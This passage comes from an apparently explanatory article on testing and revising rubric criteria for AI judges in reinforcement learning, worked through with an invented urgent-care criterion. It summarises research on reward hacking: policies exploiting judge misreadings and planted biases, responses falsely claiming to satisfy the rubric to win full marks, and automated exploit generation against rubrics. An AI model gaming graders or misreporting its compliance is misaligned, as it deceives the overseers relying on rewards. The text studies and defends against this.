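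In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split criteria that listed several items, divided the points equally, and had the same judge grade the same responses again. On the conversations affected, splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 percentage points, because responses could now earn partial credit. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, because a response with one item no longer earned full points. If the judge had only become more lenient, both sets of scores would have risen. The effect reverses for criteria that subtract points.

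The six models ranked in the same order after the split. That is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, where partial credit can change which responses to a prompt the procedure reinforces.

Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "all of" may be exactly what an author intended. This is true in the invented example, so the author keeps the original weight of 6 and has the reward program award it only if the judge passes the response on all three criteria. However, a complete response now needs three correct verdicts to receive its points. If the judge gets each verdict right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the response receives them only 91% of the time.

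Splitting the requirement also differs from splitting the response. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had judges decide how well a reference text supported an answer. Judges that listed the answer's claims and checked each one did poorly when the label depended on completeness, presumably because a missing fact never appears on such a list. On one dataset, judges that listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the answer were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judges that assessed the answer as a whole. The new urgent-care criteria work like this second method, because the judge takes each requirement and looks for it in the response. However, Zhang's labels came mostly from a fixed construction rule. On 60 answers that one person labelled more loosely, judges that listed the answer's claims did slightly better than judges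 that assessed the answer as a whole.

### A test of the whole cycle with human raters

The fullest published test of this cycle of interviewing, rewriting and retesting used human raters. In *Using Rater Cognition to Improve Generalizability of an Assessment of Scientific Argumentation*, Borowiec and Castle (2019) studied a rubric for short scientific arguments by pupils in grades 4 to 6. In one task, pupils said whether a block of clay keeps its volume when rolled into a ball, and why. Raters gave each argument a single score from 0 to 3 for its evidence and reasoning, and often disagreed.

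Borowiec and Castle interviewed five of the raters. Each rater thought aloud while scoring three responses and answered questions such as "Why didn't you choose score Y?" Some of the problems closely resemble the invented judge's. All five raters said that evidence or reasoning was sometimes only implicit, and one described inferring that a pupil must have reasoned to reach the answer. Four treated words like "because" as a sign of reasoning, although pupils also use them to repeat a claim. The rubric required raters to ignore whether the answer was correct, and all five found this hard.

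The researchers made five changes:

- Raters scored evidence and reasoning separately, each as 0 or 1.
- They recorded whether the science was correct before scoring the argument, so that it would distract them less.
- The rubric defined evidence and reasoning for each task, and specified that mathematical reasoning counts.
- A note warned that "because" does not by itself show reasoning.
- Examples came with explanations of their scores.

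Raters using the new rubric were also told not to infer much about what a pupil meant and, when in doubt, to "place the burden of proof on the student". An author could give a judge a similar instruction about unstated reasons.

Four new raters then scored 84 responses with the old rubric and again with the new one. Borowiec and Castle calculated two coefficients, each the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between pupils:

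$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pupil}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pupil}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}},\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pupil}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pupil}}+\sigma^2_{\text{abs}}}$$

Generalizability counts only error that could change how the pupils rank, while dependability also counts error that shifts everyone's score, such as error caused by a strict rater.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
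| Variance between pupils | 0.072 | 0.103 |
| Relative error | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| Absolute error | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Generalizability | 0.619 | 0.664 |
| Dependability | 0.535 | 0.614 |

Both coefficients rose because the new scores varied more from pupil to pupil, even though both kinds of error grew slightly. Agreement between raters on the overall argument rose for three of the four tasks and fell for the fourth, from an intraclass correlation of 0.60 to 0.56. Raters also differed more in how they applied the new rubric to different tasks.

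Borowiec and Castle were the experts, so how often raters matched the experts' scores is the most relevant result for checking intended meaning. Raters matched them on 62% of the old overall scores and on about 73% of the new scores for evidence and for reasoning. But the new scores were easier to match because they had two possible values instead of four. When the researchers put both rubrics on the same three-level scale, raters matched the experts on 64.7% of the old scores and 64.3% of the new ones. The changes made the scores more consistent but didn't bring the combined scores closer to the experts'.

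Even the gain in consistency is uncertain, because the raters had more practice by the time they used the new rubric. All four used the old one first, since seeing the new definitions earlier would have influenced them. A tester can avoid this problem with an AI judge by running each wording in a fresh conversation.

The study also had no comparison group that used a rubric revised in another way, so it can't show whether the interviews led to better edits than ordinary careful rewriting would have.

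### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

*Agreement Without Alignment* includes such a comparison, although it chose what to edit based on disagreement between AI judges and held no interviews. An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into smaller clauses. Five judges from three companies then gave a verdict and a short reason for each clause on a set of development items. For each quality that a rubric covered, the researchers selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half. The editing model rewrote each selected clause using the disputed items and the judges' reasons, then added examples that all five judges had passed and examples that all five had failed.

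In the control condition, the same model followed the same instructions to edit an equal number of clauses, chosen at random from those not selected. If any edit with examples makes judges agree more, agreement should rise in the control too.

The researchers set their hypotheses in advance and tested the rubrics on new items from three datasets with human labels: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (chatbot replies). The table gives the change in each measure, with 95% intervals in brackets.

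| Dataset | Agreement between judges, compared with the original | Agreement between judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

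(Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people uses a different measure for each dataset, so those figures are not comparable between rows.)

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other, but editing other clauses did not. The judges had therefore interpreted the disputed clauses differently. However, the rewrites did not make the judges agree more with the human experts.

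The edits had no clear effect on the other datasets. On USR, the gain in agreement between judges fell short of the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. On HealthBench, the drop in agreement with physicians was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons. The HealthBench test was weak because the edits covered only 5 of 34 criteria, those five applied to only 15% of the test items, and none of them came with examples.

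More worryingly, agreement with people was lower after the model edited disputed clauses than after it edited the control clauses. The differences were small (0.007 to 0.022) and could be due to chance, but they appeared on all three datasets. Splitting the rubrics into clauses without rewriting them did not improve agreement on any dataset either.

This probably happened because the editing model had no information about which interpretation people held. If a clause has two reasonable readings, a clear rewrite can lead every judge to adopt the wrong one. *Agreement Without Alignment* recommends using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. A criterion's author can decide the meaning directly. In the invented example, the author only needs to decide how to judge the kinds of response that caused trouble, such as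 those that give "it's best to be careful" as a reason.

### Average human labels and the author's intention

One could object that the human labels in these datasets don't record an author's intention either. SummEval averages three experts' ratings, and HealthBench takes a majority vote of physicians. If the editing model had clarified a clause to match what the guidelines' author meant, but the raters had understood it differently, agreement with the human labels would not have risen and might have fallen.

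If a criterion is ambiguous, several ratings of the same item can be correct, and combining them into one label hides that. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the judge selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

Given this objection, the SummEval result shows only that the judges' new consensus was no closer to those experts' views. The consensus may still have been closer to the intended meaning, but the objection gives no reason to trust it, because the editing model knew neither the author's intention nor the raters' views. An author who wants to know whether a rewrite worked has to compare the judge's verdicts with their own. Borowiec and Castle came closer to this by scoring responses themselves, and found no gain on the combined score.

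### Automated attacks on a rubric

Some systems look for faults in a rubric by trying to exploit it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics meant for many different prompts. It checks whether each criterion is well formed, whether judges agree when they use it, whether it helps predict which responses people prefer, and how easily a bad response can score well. For the last check, one model writes responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. A judge scores them, and a third model, which does not see the scores, decides whether each one is an exploit.

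None of the six methods compared produced rubrics that did best on every check. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how well a rubric resisted exploits. Rubrics from two of the methods had nearly the same agreement (alpha of 0.58 and 0.56), but exploits succeeded 33% of the time against one and 52% of the time against the other. More specific criteria were not necessarily safer, because precise wording also gave the attacking model a precise target.

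Roy and colleagues tested two repairs to the rubrics their method produced. The first keeps a criterion only if the response people preferred usually scores higher on it. This raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, about level with the best competing method.

In the second repair, a model rewrites the criteria. It receives examples of responses that the judge wrongly accepted or rejected, and proposes edits from a fixed list, such as stating when a criterion applies, forbidding credit for a certain feature, capping the score, or replacing an abstract term with something observable. The system accepts an edit only if it reduces successful exploits on separate test cases without making judges agree much less. The exploit success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges (alpha) barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the limit on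 lost agreement, the success rate fell to 29.9%, but alpha fell to 0.488.

These rates are approximate, because a majority of three human annotators agreed with the third model on only 72.7% of the exploits it had confirmed. The second repair made the rubrics harder to exploit but did not change how accurately they predicted people's preferences.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for exploitable flaws in rubrics written for single prompts and revises the rubrics to fix them. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision if the flawed response now loses reward and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

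Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics by using them to pick the better of two responses. Average accuracy across nine test sets was 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote without revision. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing responses, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects. Concrete bad responses were therefore much more useful than asking a model to criticise its own rubric. When the researchers trained three small policies on the rubrics, the revised ones also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

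But every judgment about what counted as a defect came from a model, so errors in those judgments can end up in the rubric. An author can still use the attacks to find cases for the record. For example, the attacking model might produce "get any unusual symptom checked today, as it never hurts to ask", and the author can add that response with a verdict.

### How many cases to test

Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, give a formula for how many interviews are needed to find a problem. Let *p* be the share of interviews in which the problem occurs, and *d* the chance that someone notices it when it does. The probability of observing it at least once in *n* interviews is

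$$P = 1-(1-d\,p)^n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-d\,p)}$$

If a problem affects 10% of cases and the tester notices it half the time, then *dp* is 0.05, and 59 cases give a 95% chance of finding it. The table lists how many cases are needed for the same chance under other conditions.

| Share of cases affected | Always noticed | Noticed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
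| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

A tester who reads transcripts faces the situation in the right-hand column, or a worse one, because the judge may never write down its misreading. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the author's comes much closer to the middle column, although a judge can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Constructed pairs also help by making rare situations common in the test.

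The formula assumes that cases are random and independent. Twenty versions of the sentence about red streaks are closer to one case than to twenty, so the pairs should cover many health problems and styles of writing. The formula gives only the chance of seeing a problem once, not how common the problem is or whether a repair has removed it.

Blair and Conrad tested how the number of problems found grows with the number of interviews. They used 90 interviews about 60 survey questions that they had deliberately damaged, in which coders found 210 different problems. Random samples of 5 interviews contained 47 of these problems on average, while samples of 20 contained about half and samples of 50 about 80%. Serious problems took fewer interviews to find, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the serious problems had less than a 50% chance of appearing.

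Some of the 210 may have been false alarms, since more interviews also produce more false alarms. It still makes sense to test a judge on many cases, because extra cases take little effort to run and a handful will miss many problems.

### The retest

The retest must use new cases for two reasons. The author wrote the new wording while looking at the old failures and even copied "to be on the safe side" from them, so success on the old pairs would show only that the judge can match a phrase. Some old failures may also have been chance errors, which would tend to disappear in a second run even with the old wording. The tester reruns the first 20 pairs only to check that the rewrite has not caused new failures.

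Before the retest, the author decides what result would be good enough. The lower end of the 95% interval must be above 80%, and no single misreading may account for more than two errors. Deciding in advance prevents the author from rewriting the criterion until a lucky result appears.

The tester writes 60 new pairs, 20 for each requirement, and the author confirms the intended verdicts as before. A pair counts as correct if the judge passes the complete response on all three criteria and fails the other response on at least one. These are the invented results:

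| Requirement that differs | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 20 | 20 |
| Same-day care in person | 20 | 19 |
| Reason | 20 | 18 |
| All | 60 | 57 |

The judge gets 57 of the 60 pairs right (95%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 98% by Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 100%. When the tester runs the old criterion on the same pairs, the judge gets 33 right (55%), so the new pairs are not simply easier than the first ones.

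One of the three errors is in the same-day care pair, where the judge fails a complete response that says a doctor should look at the wound "before tonight", apparently because the words "same day" are missing. The old criterion was too lenient, but stricter wording can make a judge reject good responses. The other errors are in the two reason pairs, where the judge accepts "because the clinic closes at six", which is a reason to hurry but doesn't explain what the sign could indicate.

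The result meets the author's rule, so the author stops rewriting. The author could add the closing time as another counterexample, but that would change the criterion again and require another set of new pairs. Instead, the author notes it as a weakness to watch for during training.

The judge may still be noticeably weaker on the reason requirement, because only 20 pairs tested it and the interval for its accuracy on them runs from about 70% to 97%. The overall 95% also does not estimate how often the judge will be right about the policy's ordinary responses, because the tester built the pairs to be difficult.

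### When to drop a criterion

Sometimes no rewrite is good enough, and it is better to drop the criterion. The clearest case is when its author can't give consistent verdicts on it, or when team members still disagree after discussing the borderline cases, because the judge then has no single intended meaning to follow. Another is when the judge still misreads the criterion after two or three rewrites and no other affordable judge does better.

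*Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and revises rubrics, also removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can satisfy. "Encourages the user to look after their health" would be such a criterion, since almost any reply to a health question does that. A policy can learn to satisfy easy criteria like this instead of harder ones.

Disagreement between judges is a less reliable reason. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) drops criteria on which judges often disagree, and on one benchmark this raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. That is a better result than *Agreement Without Alignment* obtained by rewriting disputed clauses, but part of the gain may come from leaving out the hardest questions. The judges' remaining verdicts were still too lenient, passing 56% to 63% of items when human labelers passed 47%.

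Dropping a criterion also removes the reward for something the author wanted. If the author dropped the urgent-care criteria but still rewarded brevity, training would favour answers that leave the warning out. The author may do better to keep a narrower criterion that the judge can apply, such as one that requires only a named warning sign, and have people check the rest on a sample of responses.

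## What training does with a criterion the judge misreads

In the retest, the invented judge twice accepted "because the clinic closes at six" as a statement of what a warning sign could indicate. Ordinary answers to health questions seldom contain such sentences, but training can make them common because the policy learns to write whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

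### How a rare error spreads

Group Relative Policy Optimization, Mahmoud and colleagues' training method, turns the reward *r* of response *i* into an advantage *A*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, give the usual formula:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely, and a larger advantage has more effect. Suppose none of 16 responses includes what the warning sign could indicate, but one includes the clinic's closing time. The judge passes only that response on the reason criterion. If we ignore all other criteria and set the reward to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, that response gets an advantage of about 3.9. If the judge had passed half the group, each passing response would have got an advantage of only 1. Training therefore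 reinforces each occurrence of the closing-time sentence most strongly while the sentence is still rare.

The sentence also fits almost any answer that recommends a clinic, whereas a real explanation requires the policy to have learned what each sign means. Training keeps reinforcing the sentence until all the responses in a group earn the same reward.

Random errors do much less damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses them with a quantity *J*, the share of good responses the judge accepts minus the share of bad responses it accepts. If *J* is positive, random errors mainly slow learning. If *J* is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, bad responses come to dominate its output. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can also lower the final result when the length of training is fixed.

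A judge that misreads a criterion errs systematically. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They cite experiments on arithmetic tasks in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the policy ended up answering 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. The policy did not learn to exploit a word that triggered the error only half the time.

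*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which reports these experiments, also shows that a low error rate before training is weak evidence that training will go well. The researchers had a checker accept numbers close to the right answer, then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely on one side of that answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because all the errors now pushed it in the same direction. The checkers were rule-based, so the figures don't apply to AI judges, but the mechanism should.

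### Measuring how much of the gain is false

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this process with AI judges and rubrics. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They trained it separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

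Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the training judge had newly credited on 300 test prompts. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected:

$$\text{Exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}\,U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}}$$

*w* is the weight of criterion *k* for prompt *i*. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint *t* but did not at the previous one, and *U* is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 40, and all three reference judges reject criteria that make up 26 of that, the rate is 65%.

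| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the reference majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's latest apparent gains were false. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

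The 65% is the share of newly credited criteria that the judge got wrong, not the share of all credited criteria. Even a policy that has stopped changing writes a fresh response at each checkpoint, so some criteria will be newly credited by chance, and a lenient judge will get some of those wrong. The rise in the rate is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its level.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, support this interpretation. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the reward from the weak judge was at or near its highest at the end. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

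The remaining 15% to 28% under the strong judge is harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did. Some of the disputed credits may therefore come from errors by the reference judges or from criteria with two reasonable readings. The study also ran each configuration only once, so it can't show how much the results vary between training runs.

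### Three kinds of error

Across the four runs, the reference judges unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations for each case and wrote one sentence on why the training judge was wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, and a smaller model assigned each case to one. The last two columns of the table apply these kinds of error to the urgent-care example. The choice of tests is inferred from how the tests work, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not run them.

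| Kind of error | Share | Invented example | Tests likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Passing a response that names and explains the sign but never mentions same-day care | Minimal pairs that remove one requirement at a time |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Crediting a reason that the judge worked out for itself | Think-aloud transcripts, and probes that ask for a quotation |
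| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Accepting a nurse helpline as in-person care | Minimal pairs with a near miss, and probes about what a term covers |

Rewording the criterion would probably expose none of them, because the wrong verdicts would stay the same.

In nearly all errors of the first kind (32.9% of all cases), the judge accepted one required element and ignored another, even though the grading prompt said a response must meet every part of a criterion. In one group of errors of the second kind (16.6% of all cases), the judge found the main claim but did not notice that the required reason or qualification was missing. The original urgent-care judge made the same mistake.

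The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of grading with rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. That is plausible, but one model described all the cases and another sorted them, which could make the proportions look more similar than they are. Either way, a tester with little time could start with minimal pairs for these three errors.

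### When the judge is right and the response is worse

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original policy with one trained on medical prompts using the strong judge. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's response on 78.4% when they judged without it.

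They also rated the responses on a seven-point scale without using the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics probably explain this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded something the response contained and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content.

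The reversal may be exaggerated because the judges without a rubric were instructed to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Still, all three judges found more factual errors after training. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, overall quality fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the study's own prompts. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways.

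This finding limits what tests of understanding can achieve. A response could meet all three urgent-care criteria but put the warning after several screens of general advice about wounds. The judge would be right to pass it. Neither a probe nor a minimal pair for those criteria would reveal a problem, because the judge reads them correctly and the author never required the warning to be easy to find.

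*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes much of it to adding up the criteria separately. If each criterion earns its own points, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the lost points on easier criteria. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its *coverage* (its score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual prompts) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its *appropriateness* (its score on physicians' criteria kept out of training) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one response to an emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

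The researchers then kept the text of every criterion but awarded points only when a response met all the criteria in a group. Appropriateness ended at 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Halving the maximum response length recovered almost nothing (27.1). Their full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions that void its points, reached 36.8. Scoring the criteria separately therefore causes part of the loss, but most of the loss remains, and omissions may explain some of that. The urgent-care criteria are already grouped, so a response earns their 6 points only if it meets all three.

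Before training, a criterion's author can look for omissions by deleting the most important sentence from a good response and checking whether the reward falls. In the same study, researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

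### Policies that exploit a judge's biases

A judge may also reward features that no criterion mentions, such as a flattering tone. In real training these preferences overlap, and nobody knows when the policy began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided these problems by adding a known bias. One judge scored responses normally, and a second added 0.5 if a response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format.

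The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of instruction-following tasks). The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They counted exploitation as starting when the rewarded score diverged from the normal score and the feature became common among high-scoring responses.

| Dataset | Feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
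|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. Within each dataset, the policy found features sooner when they were more strongly associated with success. There were only six runs, but this association is a reasonable explanation for the timing, since training reinforces everything in a successful response, including features that did not contribute to the success. The closing-time sentence would probably spread early because it tends to occur in responses that already recommend same-day care.

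A policy that learns to exploit a bias can end up scoring lower than it did before training. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the policy's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise left it at 36.1.

Policies also learn to exploit such weaknesses when nobody has planted them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate responses that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric, then trained it on rubric rewards for science questions. The policy's responses increasingly claimed to meet the rubric without providing the content it required. One response stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks.

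By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this policy's responses. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second policy had first learned from the larger model's feedback on its own responses. The search flagged 1.7% of this second policy's responses, and its average score barely changed.

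OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality tended to favour responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other responses to the same problem. The case shows that a reward for an intended style can reinforce an unintended word, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a judge applied a written criterion, so we can't confirm that a judge misread one.

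Mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. A tester who finds a suspicious phrase should therefore also search for it in responses to prompts whose rubrics don't include the criterion. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

### Rubric Dropout

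A policy can exploit a misread criterion more easily if that criterion counts toward the reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. The judge scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. This method doesn't change the rubric's text, whereas *Rubric Armor* repairs the rubric before training.

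The mathematics explains what dropout can be expected to do. Let δ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion *k* and the group's average verdict on it, and let *f* be the probability of dropping each criterion. Before division by the standard deviation, the response's advantage *u* has the following mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

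On average, dropout only shrinks the advantage, so a misread criterion still pushes the policy in the same direction. But dropout makes the push noisier when the advantage comes from one criterion than when it comes from several. If each criterion is dropped with a probability of one half, an advantage of 6 has a standard deviation of 3 when it comes from one criterion and about 1.2 when six criteria contribute 1 each. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

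They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to new questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

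| Model size and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout, so dropout helps mainly by reducing the decline afterwards. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none (a score of 27.7 for the largest model in medicine), as did giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most (27.0).

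The gains in science are fairly large, but the medical ones may be due to chance. Almost every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the run without dropout.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. This improved the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. However, the largest gain, for the 4-billion model in medicine, is measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs, and there would probably have been no gain over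 the other run.

Dropout reduces the damage without correcting the judge. In medicine, the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2% for the largest model. In the urgent-care rubric, if the program dropped only the reason criterion, a response with no reason could earn all 6 points, so the author should have the program drop the three criteria together or not at all.

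### Checks during training

A judge that passed its tests before training can do worse later, because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger. They recommend counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses separately, on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

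A reference judge can grade a sample of those outputs. Grading every response would be too expensive (the stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* costs about 20 times as much as the training judge), but grading a few hundred every 20 or 25 steps is affordable. Changes in the gap between the two judges' scores matter more than its size. If the reference judge is stricter by a constant amount, its scores will be lower throughout training, but that can't explain why they fall while the training judge's scores rise.

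Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that fooled the reference judge as well. A reference judge might also share the training judge's misreading and accept a closing time as a reason. The criterion's author therefore needs to read some of the newly credited responses too.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another check that requires no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those responses with and without the rubric:

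$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of response *o*. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training, which the team could have used as a signal to stop.

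The gap can't show which criterion the judge has misread. It also depends on how the policy understands the rubric, so it probably wouldn't reveal a misreading that the policy shares. It also can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

A language model can also search the training records for new habits. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and counts how often it occurs. Across six runs, the best version's estimate of when exploitation began was off by no more than 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined responses one at a time each missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The policy exploited the bonus in every run, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

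The most direct check on a particular criterion is to repeat its tests with the policy's newest outputs. In the invented example, the tester keeps 200 health questions fixed and collects new responses during training. The author reads every response that the judge passes on the reason criterion and counts those that give only a reason to hurry. These are the invented results:

| Training step | Passed by the judge | Only a reason to hurry | Real explanations |
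|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 2 | 82 |
| 50 | 101 | 4 | 97 |
| 100 | 126 | 17 | 109 |
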